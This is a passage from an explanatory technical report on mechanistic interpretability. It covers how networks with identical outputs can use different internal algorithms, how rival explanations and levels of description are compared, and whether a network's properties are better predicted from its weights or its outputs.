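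Small differences between scores are weaker evidence that two networks differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another sentence task. For the smaller size, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The estimated standard deviation over all possible examples was only 0.21 points, so most of the spread was due to the particular examples in the test set. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality.

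### Two algorithms for the same sums

Networks can also reach the same answer to every possible question by different steps. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. People do similar sums with a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that sets the spacing.

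Some networks then added the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The researchers call this method the Clock. Others took the midpoint between the two points and worked out the answer from its direction, a method they call the Pizza because it divides the inside of the circle into slices. Both methods give every candidate answer c a score, and the network picks the candidate with the highest:

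Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula does not depend on c, so as long as it isn't zero, both formulas give the same answer the highest score. But it makes the gaps between the Pizza's scores smaller for some pairs. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the Clock gives the correct answer to 10 + 3 a score of 1, while the Pizza gives it 0.26. For 9 + 3, the midpoint is the centre of the clock face, and the Pizza gives every hour a score of zero. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite. The networks also combine several circles with different spacings, so pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are further from opposite on another. Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on sums they had not seen in training.

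The two networks have the same function if the output is the chosen answer, but not if it is the full list of scores. Software that picks answers at random, weighted by the scores, would make more mistakes with the Pizza network on nearly opposite pairs. The two descriptions also predict different effects of an edit. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on that distance. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's remaining scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

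The researchers could largely predict from a network's architecture which of the two algorithms it would learn. They varied how far a network could use attention, from not at all to fully. Networks with little attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those with more tended to learn the Clock. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher level of attention. This applies only to the networks that arranged numbers in circles, about a third of the one-layer networks they trained. The others used different arrangements, such as lines, which the team did not analyse in detail.

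In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are different algorithms, arguing that both are versions of one method related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to that theorem, a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of units in the network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining the groups leaves one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a related idea, that the networks compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

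Both views can be right at different levels of description. The shared method explains why all these networks get the correct answer and roughly how many circles they need. But the score formula in McCracken and colleagues' proof omits the Pizza's extra factor, so it would not predict which sums are difficult for a Pizza network.

### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs match even more closely. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input that matters. Each hidden unit's activations can also be drawn as a picture.

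One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the parents of the next generation. The researchers rewrote it as an ordinary layered network, then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

The two networks are very different internally. The bred network has left-right symmetry from its early layers onward, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patterns, and the image becomes symmetrical only at the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. Changing certain weights in the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changing the trained network's weights distorted the picture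 without any clear meaning.

The description "it draws a symmetrical skull" therefore predicts both networks equally well until somebody changes a weight. After that, it still predicts the bred network fairly well but the trained network poorly. Network A and its rescaled copy also respond differently to the same edit, though the difference is much smaller.

The evidence covers a few small networks. Kumar and colleagues selected the weight changes they show, but they also published the full set, and they found similar results for two other pictures and for networks with only ReLU units. Their suggestion that large language models have the same kind of disorder is much less certain. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for different objects could explain this, but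 mistakes in the output cannot establish what mechanisms the model used. The researchers also acknowledge that such mistakes are harder to find in newer models.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on another simple task. The networks had to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all were 100% accurate. The researchers looked for the smallest group of hidden units in each network that carried this information. They counted a group as carrying it if copying the group's activations from a run on another input changed the answer accordingly more than 90% of the time. The smallest group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

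### Many explanations of one network

Networks with the same outputs can work differently, and even the inside of a single network can have several explanations. Looking inside the network one wants to predict therefore may not settle how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual tests for mechanistic explanations rule out all but one. A mechanistic explanation states what algorithm a network carries out and which parts of the network carry out each step.

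One way to search for an explanation is to find a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections, and then interpret it. The circuit error is the share of inputs for which the circuit, run on its own, gives a different answer from the full network. An interpretation assigns a meaning to each unit's activations, for example "above 0.5 means true". It is consistent if these meanings always follow from one another as the proposed algorithm requires.

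The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for units that match its steps. To test a match, researchers set a step of the algorithm to the value it would have on another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same result. The share of tests in which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy, which is 1 for a perfect match.

Méloux and colleagues applied these tests to networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and returns true if either check succeeds.

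The team found 85 zero-error circuits in this network, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network, including some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

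Training each network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. A more demanding task may therefore rule out some explanations, but it does not seem to rule out all of them. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some alternative explanations of a network are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that changing the coordinates of a hidden variable, or adding a variable that has no effect on the output, produces a different circuit that is just as faithful. These changes resemble the exact symmetries of the weights, and anyone counting explanations should count the resulting circuits as one. Méloux and colleagues left out some trivial duplicates, such as those that swap the labels for true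 and false, but many of the explanations they counted still differ in the algorithm they describe or where they locate it.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own results, which is that an explanation may not need to be the only valid one if it is good enough for its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same experimental predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

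The reply is convincing for ordinary outputs. All 85 zero-error circuits give the same answers as the full XOR network on the tested inputs, so anyone can use any of them to predict those answers. On other inputs, the circuits may disagree with the network and with each other, as Networks A and B do on negative numbers.

The explanations can also make different predictions about what happens when part of the network changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A predicts every output correctly, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them because they are the same size. But suppose X is 1 and an engineer sets A to 0. The output stays at 1 because of B, whereas the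 circuit with only A predicts 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way if the engineer sets B to 0 instead. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every such change.

An engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a network by disabling the units responsible would need this last kind of explanation. An engineer who relied on a smaller circuit could disable one pathway and leave the other working, even if that circuit predicted the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly.

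Researchers have since looked for multiple circuits in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in Pythia, a family of research models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a mathematical reason to expect it. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some with little overlap must produce almost the same final values. These small differences do not change the model's answer if it leads the alternatives by a clear margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. It found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

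It's less clear how often the alternatives would lead to different forecasts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts that defined a behaviour produced markedly different circuits. This instability would matter little to a forecaster if those circuits all led to the same predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from different reasonable analyses could not stand in for one another.

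## How levels of description can be compared

Several descriptions can fit the same network, so a forecaster needs a way to choose between them. Researchers have proposed comparing them by how accurate their forecasts are, how long they are, how well their steps match the network's own, and how strongly their parts affect one another. These measures can rank the same two descriptions in opposite orders.

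### Forecasts at an equal budget

The most direct comparison is to give the same predictor each description in turn, with the same resources, and check its forecasts. Probabilistic forecasts are often scored with log loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. A forecast of 80% has a loss of 0.32 bits if the event happens and 2.32 bits if it doesn't. Log loss penalises false certainty more severely than squared error does. If a predictor gives an event a probability of zero and the event happens, the loss is infinite.

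The fair measure of a description is how much better the same predictor scores with it than without it. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of the prompts in a test. A predictor who knows only this rate can be right 90% of the time by always forecasting a refusal, or get an average log loss of 0.47 bits by always forecasting a 90% chance of refusal. If a list of the chatbot's internal concepts raises the accuracy to 92%, the list has added two percentage points. Normalized simulatability gain, a score for explanations of language models, divides the improvement from an explanation by the largest improvement possible.

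The ranking of descriptions can change with the number of operations allowed. A forward pass through Network A takes eleven operations: six multiplications, three additions and two ReLUs. The distance sentence needs only two, a subtraction and the removal of any minus sign. With a budget of two operations, only the distance sentence gives the right output, but with eleven, both do. A fair budget also includes the work of finding the description, although that work may be spread over many later forecasts.

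Forecast accuracy also depends on the test inputs, as the match between Networks A and B on non-negative inputs showed.

### Description length

Another approach is to count the bits in a description. Suppose both of Network A's inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which take 8 bits each. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs.

| Description of Network A | Size |
|---|---|
| Table of 65,536 outputs, 8 bits each | 524,288 bits |
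| Six weights, 32 bits each | 192 bits |
| The formula abs(x1-x2), ten characters of 8 bits | 80 bits |

All three descriptions give every output correctly, but these figures leave out what the reader must already have. To use the formula, a reader must know what "abs" means, and to use the weights, a reader needs the architecture and a program for the forward pass. The figures also depend on how the weights are encoded. Every weight in Network A is 1 or −1, so a reader who knows this needs only one bit per weight, or 6 bits in total, which is shorter than the formula. In a network with billions of weights, a few thousand bits of shared knowledge make little difference to the total, but a better code for the weights can still reduce it substantially.

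Comparing descriptions by length alone also favours those that are short and wrong. "It always outputs 1" is very short but correct for fewer than 1% of the pairs. The principle of minimum description length, from statistics, corrects for this by adding the number of bits needed to record the actual outputs once the description is known. This number is the log loss summed over all pairs. A predictor who knows only how often each output occurs has an average log loss of about 7.7 bits per pair, so recording all the outputs would still take about 506,000 bits, hardly less than the full table. The formula gives every output correctly, so its total stays at 80 bits.

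Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanation as a kind of compression. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions. But they point out that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original file. A short description may also be slow to use, and researchers who want a guarantee about a network measure the length of a proof rather than the length of a description.

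Even a short, accurate formula may not describe how the network reaches its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's. Testing whether the steps match requires changing something inside the network.

### Swapping values between two runs

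*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) examines when a simpler account of a network is faithful to its weights and activation functions. Such an account can leave out variables, merge several variables into one, and merge several values of a variable into one. For Network A, leaving out both hidden units gives an account with only inputs and an output. Merging all positive outputs into one value then gives a coarser account, which predicts only whether the inputs differ. In this theory, a behavioural description is an account with no variables between input and output.

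If an account has intermediate variables, researchers can test it with an interchange intervention, as Méloux and colleagues did in their algorithm-first search. A researcher copies the value of one part of the network from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), and makes the matching change in the account.

Two accounts of Network A both start by calculating how far x1 exceeds x2 and how far x2 exceeds x1, replacing any negative number with zero. The first difference maps to h1 and the second to h2. One account then adds the two differences, and the other takes the larger. At least one difference is always zero on an ordinary run, so both accounts predict every output correctly.

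For the base (5, 2), the hidden values are 3 and 0. For the source (1, 7), they are 0 and 6. Copying h2 from the source into the base run gives hidden values of 3 and 6, a combination that no ordinary input produces. Network A then outputs 9. The account that adds the differences also gives 9, but the account that takes the larger gives 6. These are the results for all four combinations of the two inputs:

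| Base | Source of h2 | Network A | Add the differences | Take the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | (5, 2) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (5, 2) | (1, 7) | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| (1, 7) | (5, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 7) | (1, 7) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With n inputs and one swapped variable, the interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ_b Σ_s [N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

where N(b, s) is the network's output for base b with the value from source s, H(b, s) is the account's output after the same swap, and the square bracket is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. The first account scores 100% and the second 75%. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the general formula, in which several variables can receive values from different sources at once. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies the same measure to Alpaca, a language model.

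A network can answer correctly on every input and still fail some tests that swap internal values between inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that answers correctly for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. With 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs and two internal variables to swap, there are 32 tests. The network's output differs from the proposed algorithm's in six of them, so its score is 81.25%.

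An account scores well on this measure if it predicts the effects of edits, but the score depends on which swaps the researcher tries. If the two inputs had been (5, 2) and (8, 1), h2 would have been zero in both runs, and both accounts of Network A would have scored 100%. As with refusals, the score also needs a baseline, because an account that guesses at random agrees half the time when an output has only two possible values.

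The choice of map between the account and the network matters even more. A concept may be spread over several units, so swapping one unit at a time would break it up. Suppose one unit holds a + b and another holds a − b. Swapping either unit changes both a and b. Swapping half the units' sum while keeping half their difference fixed changes only a. *Finding Alignments* therefore searches for a rotation of the activations before swapping.

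However, maps can be too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a match between network and algorithm always exists if maps can be arbitrarily complex. It also reports that more complex maps produced matches in networks that could not solve the task. A sufficiently complex map can carry out the algorithm itself. A high score is therefore convincing only if the map is simple or if it also works on inputs that were not used to choose it.

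### Descriptions that need no further detail

A chatbot or a self-driving car acts over many steps, so a useful description has to keep working as the system changes. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when a coarse description of a system can predict the system's future, at the same coarse level, as well as the full detail would. In their example, a computer runs the command c = a + b, and the value of c depends on a and b but not on the state of particular electrons in its transistors.

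For example, suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to one of those three states, each with probability 1/3. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. If an observer groups states 1 to 3 together and leaves state 4 on its own, the current group is enough to predict the next group perfectly, and knowing the exact state would not help.

Grouping state 3 with state 4 works less well. The system is certain to remain in this group from state 4, but has only a 1/3 chance of remaining from state 3. An observer who knows only the group and thinks both states equally likely would forecast a 2/3 chance, which is wrong in either case. A long stay in the group would suggest that the system is in state 4, but the observer would need many steps to learn what someone who knows the exact state knows immediately.

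Rosas and colleagues call a coarse process Z informationally closed with respect to a detailed process X if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their definition of causal closure groups together detailed histories that lead to the same forecast for Z, then groups Z's own histories in the same way. The process is causally closed if the two sets of groups correspond one to one, so that every detail that matters for Z is visible in Z. They prove that the two conditions are equivalent. But the causal reading holds only if X includes everything relevant, which for a chatbot would have to include its user.

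Their third condition, computational closure, requires the simplified theory to follow from the detailed one. Merging some of the classes that predict the detailed process must produce the classes that predict the coarse process. If a coarse description depends only on the system's current state, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but computational closure does not guarantee informational closure. Starting the system from an unusual mix of states can also make computational closure fail, but not causal closure.

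Descriptions of a chatbot can easily fail these conditions. For example, "It is writing in English" is not closed, because the exact words can help to predict the language of later text. After "The French word for dog is", the next word will probably be French.

A description can be self-sufficient, and therefore closed, but still useless. If part of a system is pure noise, a description of only that part is closed, because nothing in the system could improve a forecast of the noise. A description that puts every state into one group is also closed. Rosas and colleagues identify both as trivial because a single class of histories is enough to predict them. A closed description may also leave out what the forecaster wants to predict. Of the 15 ways to group the four states above, six are closed, and one of those six has only one group.

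Few descriptions of a real network would be perfectly closed. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) therefore proposes measuring two errors. The first is the error in reproducing the system's behaviour at the coarse level, and the second comes from using a coarse state in place of the detailed states it groups together.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has made the stronger claim that a coarse description can be more informative than a fully detailed one. He developed the theory in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) illustrates the idea with a gas. Its molecules collide in seemingly random ways, but the gas as a whole follows reliable thermodynamic laws.

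Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures a description's causal strength by its effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and observes the next state. Effective information is the mutual information between the state that the experimenter set and the state that followed:

EI = H(next state) − average of H(next state, given the state that was set)

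H is uncertainty in bits, which is log₂ k for k equally likely possibilities. In the four-state system, all four next states are equally likely overall, so the first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After the experimenter sets state 1, 2 or 3, three next states are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty, while setting state 4 leaves none. The average uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.189 bits, so the detailed level scores 2 − 1.189 = 0.81 bits.

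At the coarse level, the experimenter sets the group "1 to 3" half the time and state 4 half the time. Each group always leads to itself, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Hoel calls it causal emergence when the coarse level scores higher than the fine level.

Hoel compares a coarse description to an error-correcting code for sending messages over a noisy line. A sender could use the four states to send two bits per step, but the random moves would garble many of the messages. A sender who uses only the two groups can send one bit per step without errors.

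Effective information is higher for descriptions in which every state has a reliable and distinctive effect, but it can also be higher for a grouping that hides a real difference. Suppose a system has three states. State 1 leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. State 2 leads to each of them with probability 0.4 and to state 3 with probability 0.2, and state 3 never changes. The detailed description scores 0.73 bits, and merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.76. But the merged description gives a 10% chance of moving to state 3, when the true chance is 0 from state 1 and 20% from state 2. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, later work also required that coarse states predict the detailed ones to a chosen accuracy.

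### Where the extra information comes from

In the four-state system, the experimenter at the detailed level set state 4 a quarter of the time, but at the coarse level did so half the time. Using the same interventions at both levels removes the gain:

| How often the experimenter sets state 4 | Detailed level | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

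In the second row, states 1, 2 and 3 share the other half, with probability 1/6 each. The uncertainty about the next detailed state is then 1.79 bits, and an average of 0.79 bits remains after the experimenter sets the state. Hoel's comparison takes the detailed score from the first row and the coarse score from the second.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calls this a "normalization issue". Somebody who knows the detailed state can work out the group, but not the reverse, so the detailed state must allow forecasts at least as good as the group does. His example has eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The detailed level scores 0.54 bits, while grouping states 1 to 7 together and leaving state 8 on its own scores 1 bit. The detailed score is lower because seven of the states have the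 same effect, but anyone who knows the exact state can still forecast the next one with certainty.

Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* that using the same interventions at both levels would be unreasonable. To measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, an experimenter tries "up" and "down" equally often. Under Aaronson's rule, the experimenter would have to weight the two positions by the number of atomic arrangements for each. The measured effect would then depend on facts about atoms that have no bearing on the bulb. Hoel also acknowledged that nobody has proved that effective information is the one correct measure of causation.

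His reply makes sense if the question is how strongly one thing controls another. But a forecaster usually can't choose the interventions, because users choose a chatbot's inputs. For a fixed mix of inputs, the detailed description contains at least as much information as the coarse one. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) acknowledges that effective information as a whole shows no gain at the coarser level when the interventions match how often states actually occur, but it finds gains with other measures of causation.

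### Hoel's later theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaces effective information with measures based on sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of an effect given its cause. Necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect occurs when the system starts from some other state. In the version that uses bits, the combined score for a level with n states equals the mutual information divided by log₂ n, so its maximum is 1 at every level.

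The new theory also follows the score along a path of increasingly coarse descriptions, whereas in the original theory the best level could exclude all the others. In the four-state system, the detailed level scores 0.81/2 = 0.41. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, and adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1. Hoel treats the gains of 0.17 and 0.42 as the causal contributions of the two coarser levels, while the detailed level keeps its 0.41. In practice, the new theory is limited because the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the size of the system, and because it currently handles only one path at a time.

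The gain no longer depends on giving every state equal weight. If the experimenter sets state 4 half the time at both levels, each level still carries 1 bit, but the detailed level scores 1/2 and the coarse level scores 1. The scores differ only because that 1 bit is divided by log₂ n, the number of bits needed to name one of a level's n states. Naming a detailed state takes two bits, but one of them makes no difference to what happens next, so an observer can drop it and still forecast the next group equally well.

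Hoel separates causation from prediction. He accepts that the positions and motions of all the particles in a room could in theory predict a thermostat's reading, but argues that the room's temperature is a better account of its cause. Many arrangements of particles would have produced the same reading, so none of them was necessary. Similarly, a forward pass has no random steps, so the full list of activations would already predict the result perfectly, and any gain at a coarser level must come from different internal states that lead to the same result.

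## Predicting a network's properties by reading its weights or by running it

Researchers have used collections of trained networks, often called model zoos, to compare predictions from weights with predictions from outputs. They train thousands of small networks and record a property of each one, such as its accuracy or the task it learned. They then train other models to predict that property, some from a network's weights and others only from its outputs on a few test inputs. They test these predictors on networks that were not in the predictors' training data.

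In *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) call a predictor mechanistic if it takes the network's weights as input and functionalist if it runs the network. By this definition, a mechanistic predictor does not have to identify the network's algorithm. A functionalist predictor usually learns its test inputs, which gradient descent adjusts together with the predictor's own weights to make the network's outputs as informative as possible.

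A functionalist predictor that uses only outputs gives the same forecast for any two networks with the same function, even if they use different algorithms. That doesn't matter if the target is accuracy, which depends only on the function. A mechanistic predictor has the opposite problem, because many different lists of weights give the same function.

### Accuracy from 56 numbers

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) showed in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* that weights alone can predict accuracy very well. They trained about 120,000 image networks, 30,000 on each of four picture collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Every network had the same architecture with 4,970 weights, but training settings such as the learning algorithm and the amount of data varied. For each collection, they trained the predictors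 on half of the networks and tested them on the other half.

The best predictor combined many small decision trees. One version received all the weights, and another received only 56 statistics: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights and of the biases in each of the four layers. The score, R², is 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's average squared error to that of the best constant forecast, so a perfect predictor scores 1.

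| What the predictor received | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven training settings | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 56 statistics of the weights | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

With this predictor and this number of examples, the 56 statistics predicted accuracy better than the weights from which the researchers had calculated them. The weights contain at least as much information, but a predictor would have to sort them to find the quartiles, which decision trees do badly. Predictors also usually need fewer examples to learn from a short list.

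The score is probably high partly because the networks that failed to learn were easy to tell from the others. Many of the networks had learned almost nothing and were right about 10% of the time, as expected from guessing among ten classes. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with two of the learning algorithms, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in all the failed networks and above 0.1 in all the others.

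The result also comes from one small architecture, and the best CIFAR-10 network was only 56% accurate. The networks hardly overfitted, meaning that they did about as well on new pictures as on their training pictures, so the researchers could not tell whether their predictor was forecasting test accuracy or training accuracy.

They then applied the predictors to networks outside their training data and measured the accuracy of the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. A τ of 0.9 therefore means that 95% of pairs are in the right order. When the predictor was trained and tested on networks for the same picture collection, τ was 0.85 to 0.93. When it was trained on networks for a different collection, τ fell to between 0.60 and 0.80. For 216 much larger residual networks, which did overfit, τ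 was 0.28 to 0.59, depending on their width. A τ of 0.28 means that 64% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledged that running a network on held-out labelled images would probably predict its accuracy very well. A test on 1,000 such images has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. They left this method out because they wanted to learn what trained weights have in common. Most later comparisons also assume that the predictor has no labelled examples of the network's task.

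### Readers that ignore the order of units

The filters in these image networks have the same reordering symmetry as hidden units. A predictor that receives the weights as one long list has to learn this symmetry from examples. Researchers can train it on copies with the filters randomly reordered, or design a predictor that ignores the order.

Layer statistics ignore the order, but they also ignore which weights belong to the same unit. Network A's two hidden units have incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A second network has incoming weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the same outgoing weights. Both networks have two incoming weights of 1 and two of −1, so they have the same layer statistics. But the second network computes |x1 + x2|, so on (5, 2) it outputs 7, while network A outputs 3.

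A symmetry-aware reader uses information about which weights share a unit. In DWSNet, which Herrmann and colleagues adapted to recurrent networks, each layer of the reader calculates a new value for every weight. It combines the old value with the totals of the weight's row and column, of connected rows and columns in neighbouring layers, and of whole tables of weights. The reader learns how much each of these should count, but it applies the same multipliers to every unit in a layer. If two units swap places, their new values therefore swap too, and nothing else changes. Pooling all the values at the end then gives an output that doesn't depend on the order of the units.

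Summing each unit's incoming weights is enough to distinguish the two small networks. The sums are 0 and 0 in Network A, and 2 and −2 in the other network. Squaring these sums and adding them gives 0 for Network A and 8 for the other network, regardless of the order of the units. With enough capacity, DWSNet can approximate any well-behaved function of the weights, unlike methods that use only layer statistics.

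Other readers treat a network as a graph, with units as points and weights as links, to handle different architectures. Some also allow for rescaling or sign flips. Readers for transformers, the networks behind most language models, have to account for the invertible matrices that cancel inside attention heads. Running a network avoids this work because exact symmetries leave the outputs unchanged.

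### Running the networks instead

Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, compare the choice to the analysis of unknown software. An analyst can study the program's binary code without running it or can run the program and watch what it does, and the second approach is more common. The team tested whether the same would work for neural networks. A plain functionalist predictor runs a network f on k learned test inputs and passes the outputs to a small network C, which makes the forecast:

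ŷ = C(f(p_1), f(p_2), …, f(p_k))

They used four tasks. In two, each network draws a single picture, as the skull networks did, and the predictor has to identify the digit or item of clothing in it. In the other two, the predictor has to rank image classifiers by their accuracy on CIFAR-10. One of these uses Unterthiner and colleagues' collection, and the other a collection with varied architectures.

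| Predictor | Test inputs | Digit drawn | Clothing drawn | Accuracy, one architecture (τ) | Accuracy, varied architectures (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0 | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Graph reader | 0 | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Graph reader with outputs | 128 | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Plain running | 128 | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen | 128 | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

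On three tasks, just running the network on 128 test inputs gave better predictions than either of the predictors that read only weights. On the fourth, it matched the graph reader. With 64 inputs, it reached only 87.3% on digits, below the graph reader. On clothing, the graph reader that also received outputs had more information than just running the network provided, but it predicted worse, so the predictor's design mattered more there than the amount of information.

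The drawing tasks favour running the network. Each test input reveals the colour at one position, so 128 inputs reveal about as much as a sixth of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, whereas a method that reads the weights has to work out the picture from them. The accuracy tasks are a fairer comparison. On those, the two approaches performed similarly when the networks all had the same architecture, but running was clearly better when the architectures varied.

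Learned test inputs were no better than random ones. On the clothing task, 128 random positions gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for learned positions. For the image classifiers, Kahana and colleagues replaced the learned inputs with artificial pictures of overlapping shapes and got similar results. They suspected that the learned inputs fitted the training networks too closely. Their method, ProbeGen, makes all its test inputs with one shared generator, a stack of layers with no activation functions. The generator limits how much the inputs can vary, which reduces overfitting. ProbeGen also needed 30 to 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than the other leading methods.

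### Choosing each input in the light of earlier answers

A person questioning an unfamiliar program would normally use each answer to choose the next question. Herrmann and colleagues tested this approach on recurrent networks. They trained two collections of 1,000 networks and saved each one at nine points during training.

The networks in one collection each learned to write strings in one of 216 artificial languages with the letters a, b, c and d. Each language fixes how many more or fewer times b, c and d appear than a. In one language, b appears one more time than a, c one fewer and d two more, so "abbddd" is valid. The networks in the other collection read handwritten digits split into 49 small tiles, and each network saw all its digits rotated by the same angle.

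Six predictors of roughly similar size each had to compress a network into 16 numbers. Another network, the emulator, then used those numbers to imitate the original. The loss measured how far the emulator's probabilities were from the original's, averaged over 15 repetitions:

| Predictor | Loss, languages | Loss, digits |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four weight readers | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Fixed test inputs | 0.023 | 0.017 |
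| Inputs chosen in the light of earlier outputs | 0.015 | 0.017 |

On the languages, choosing inputs along the way gave the lowest average loss, although its 95% confidence interval overlapped slightly with the one for fixed inputs. It was also the only method that let the emulator generate valid strings about as often as the original network. But training was sometimes unstable, and choosing inputs this way brought no benefit on the digits.

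Running the networks also worked best for predicting which language or angle a network had learned. However, DWSNet was the most consistent at predicting the digit networks' accuracy, their training step, and the gap between their training and test performance. The training step is a natural target for a method that reads weights, because two networks that compute the same function may have trained for different lengths of time.

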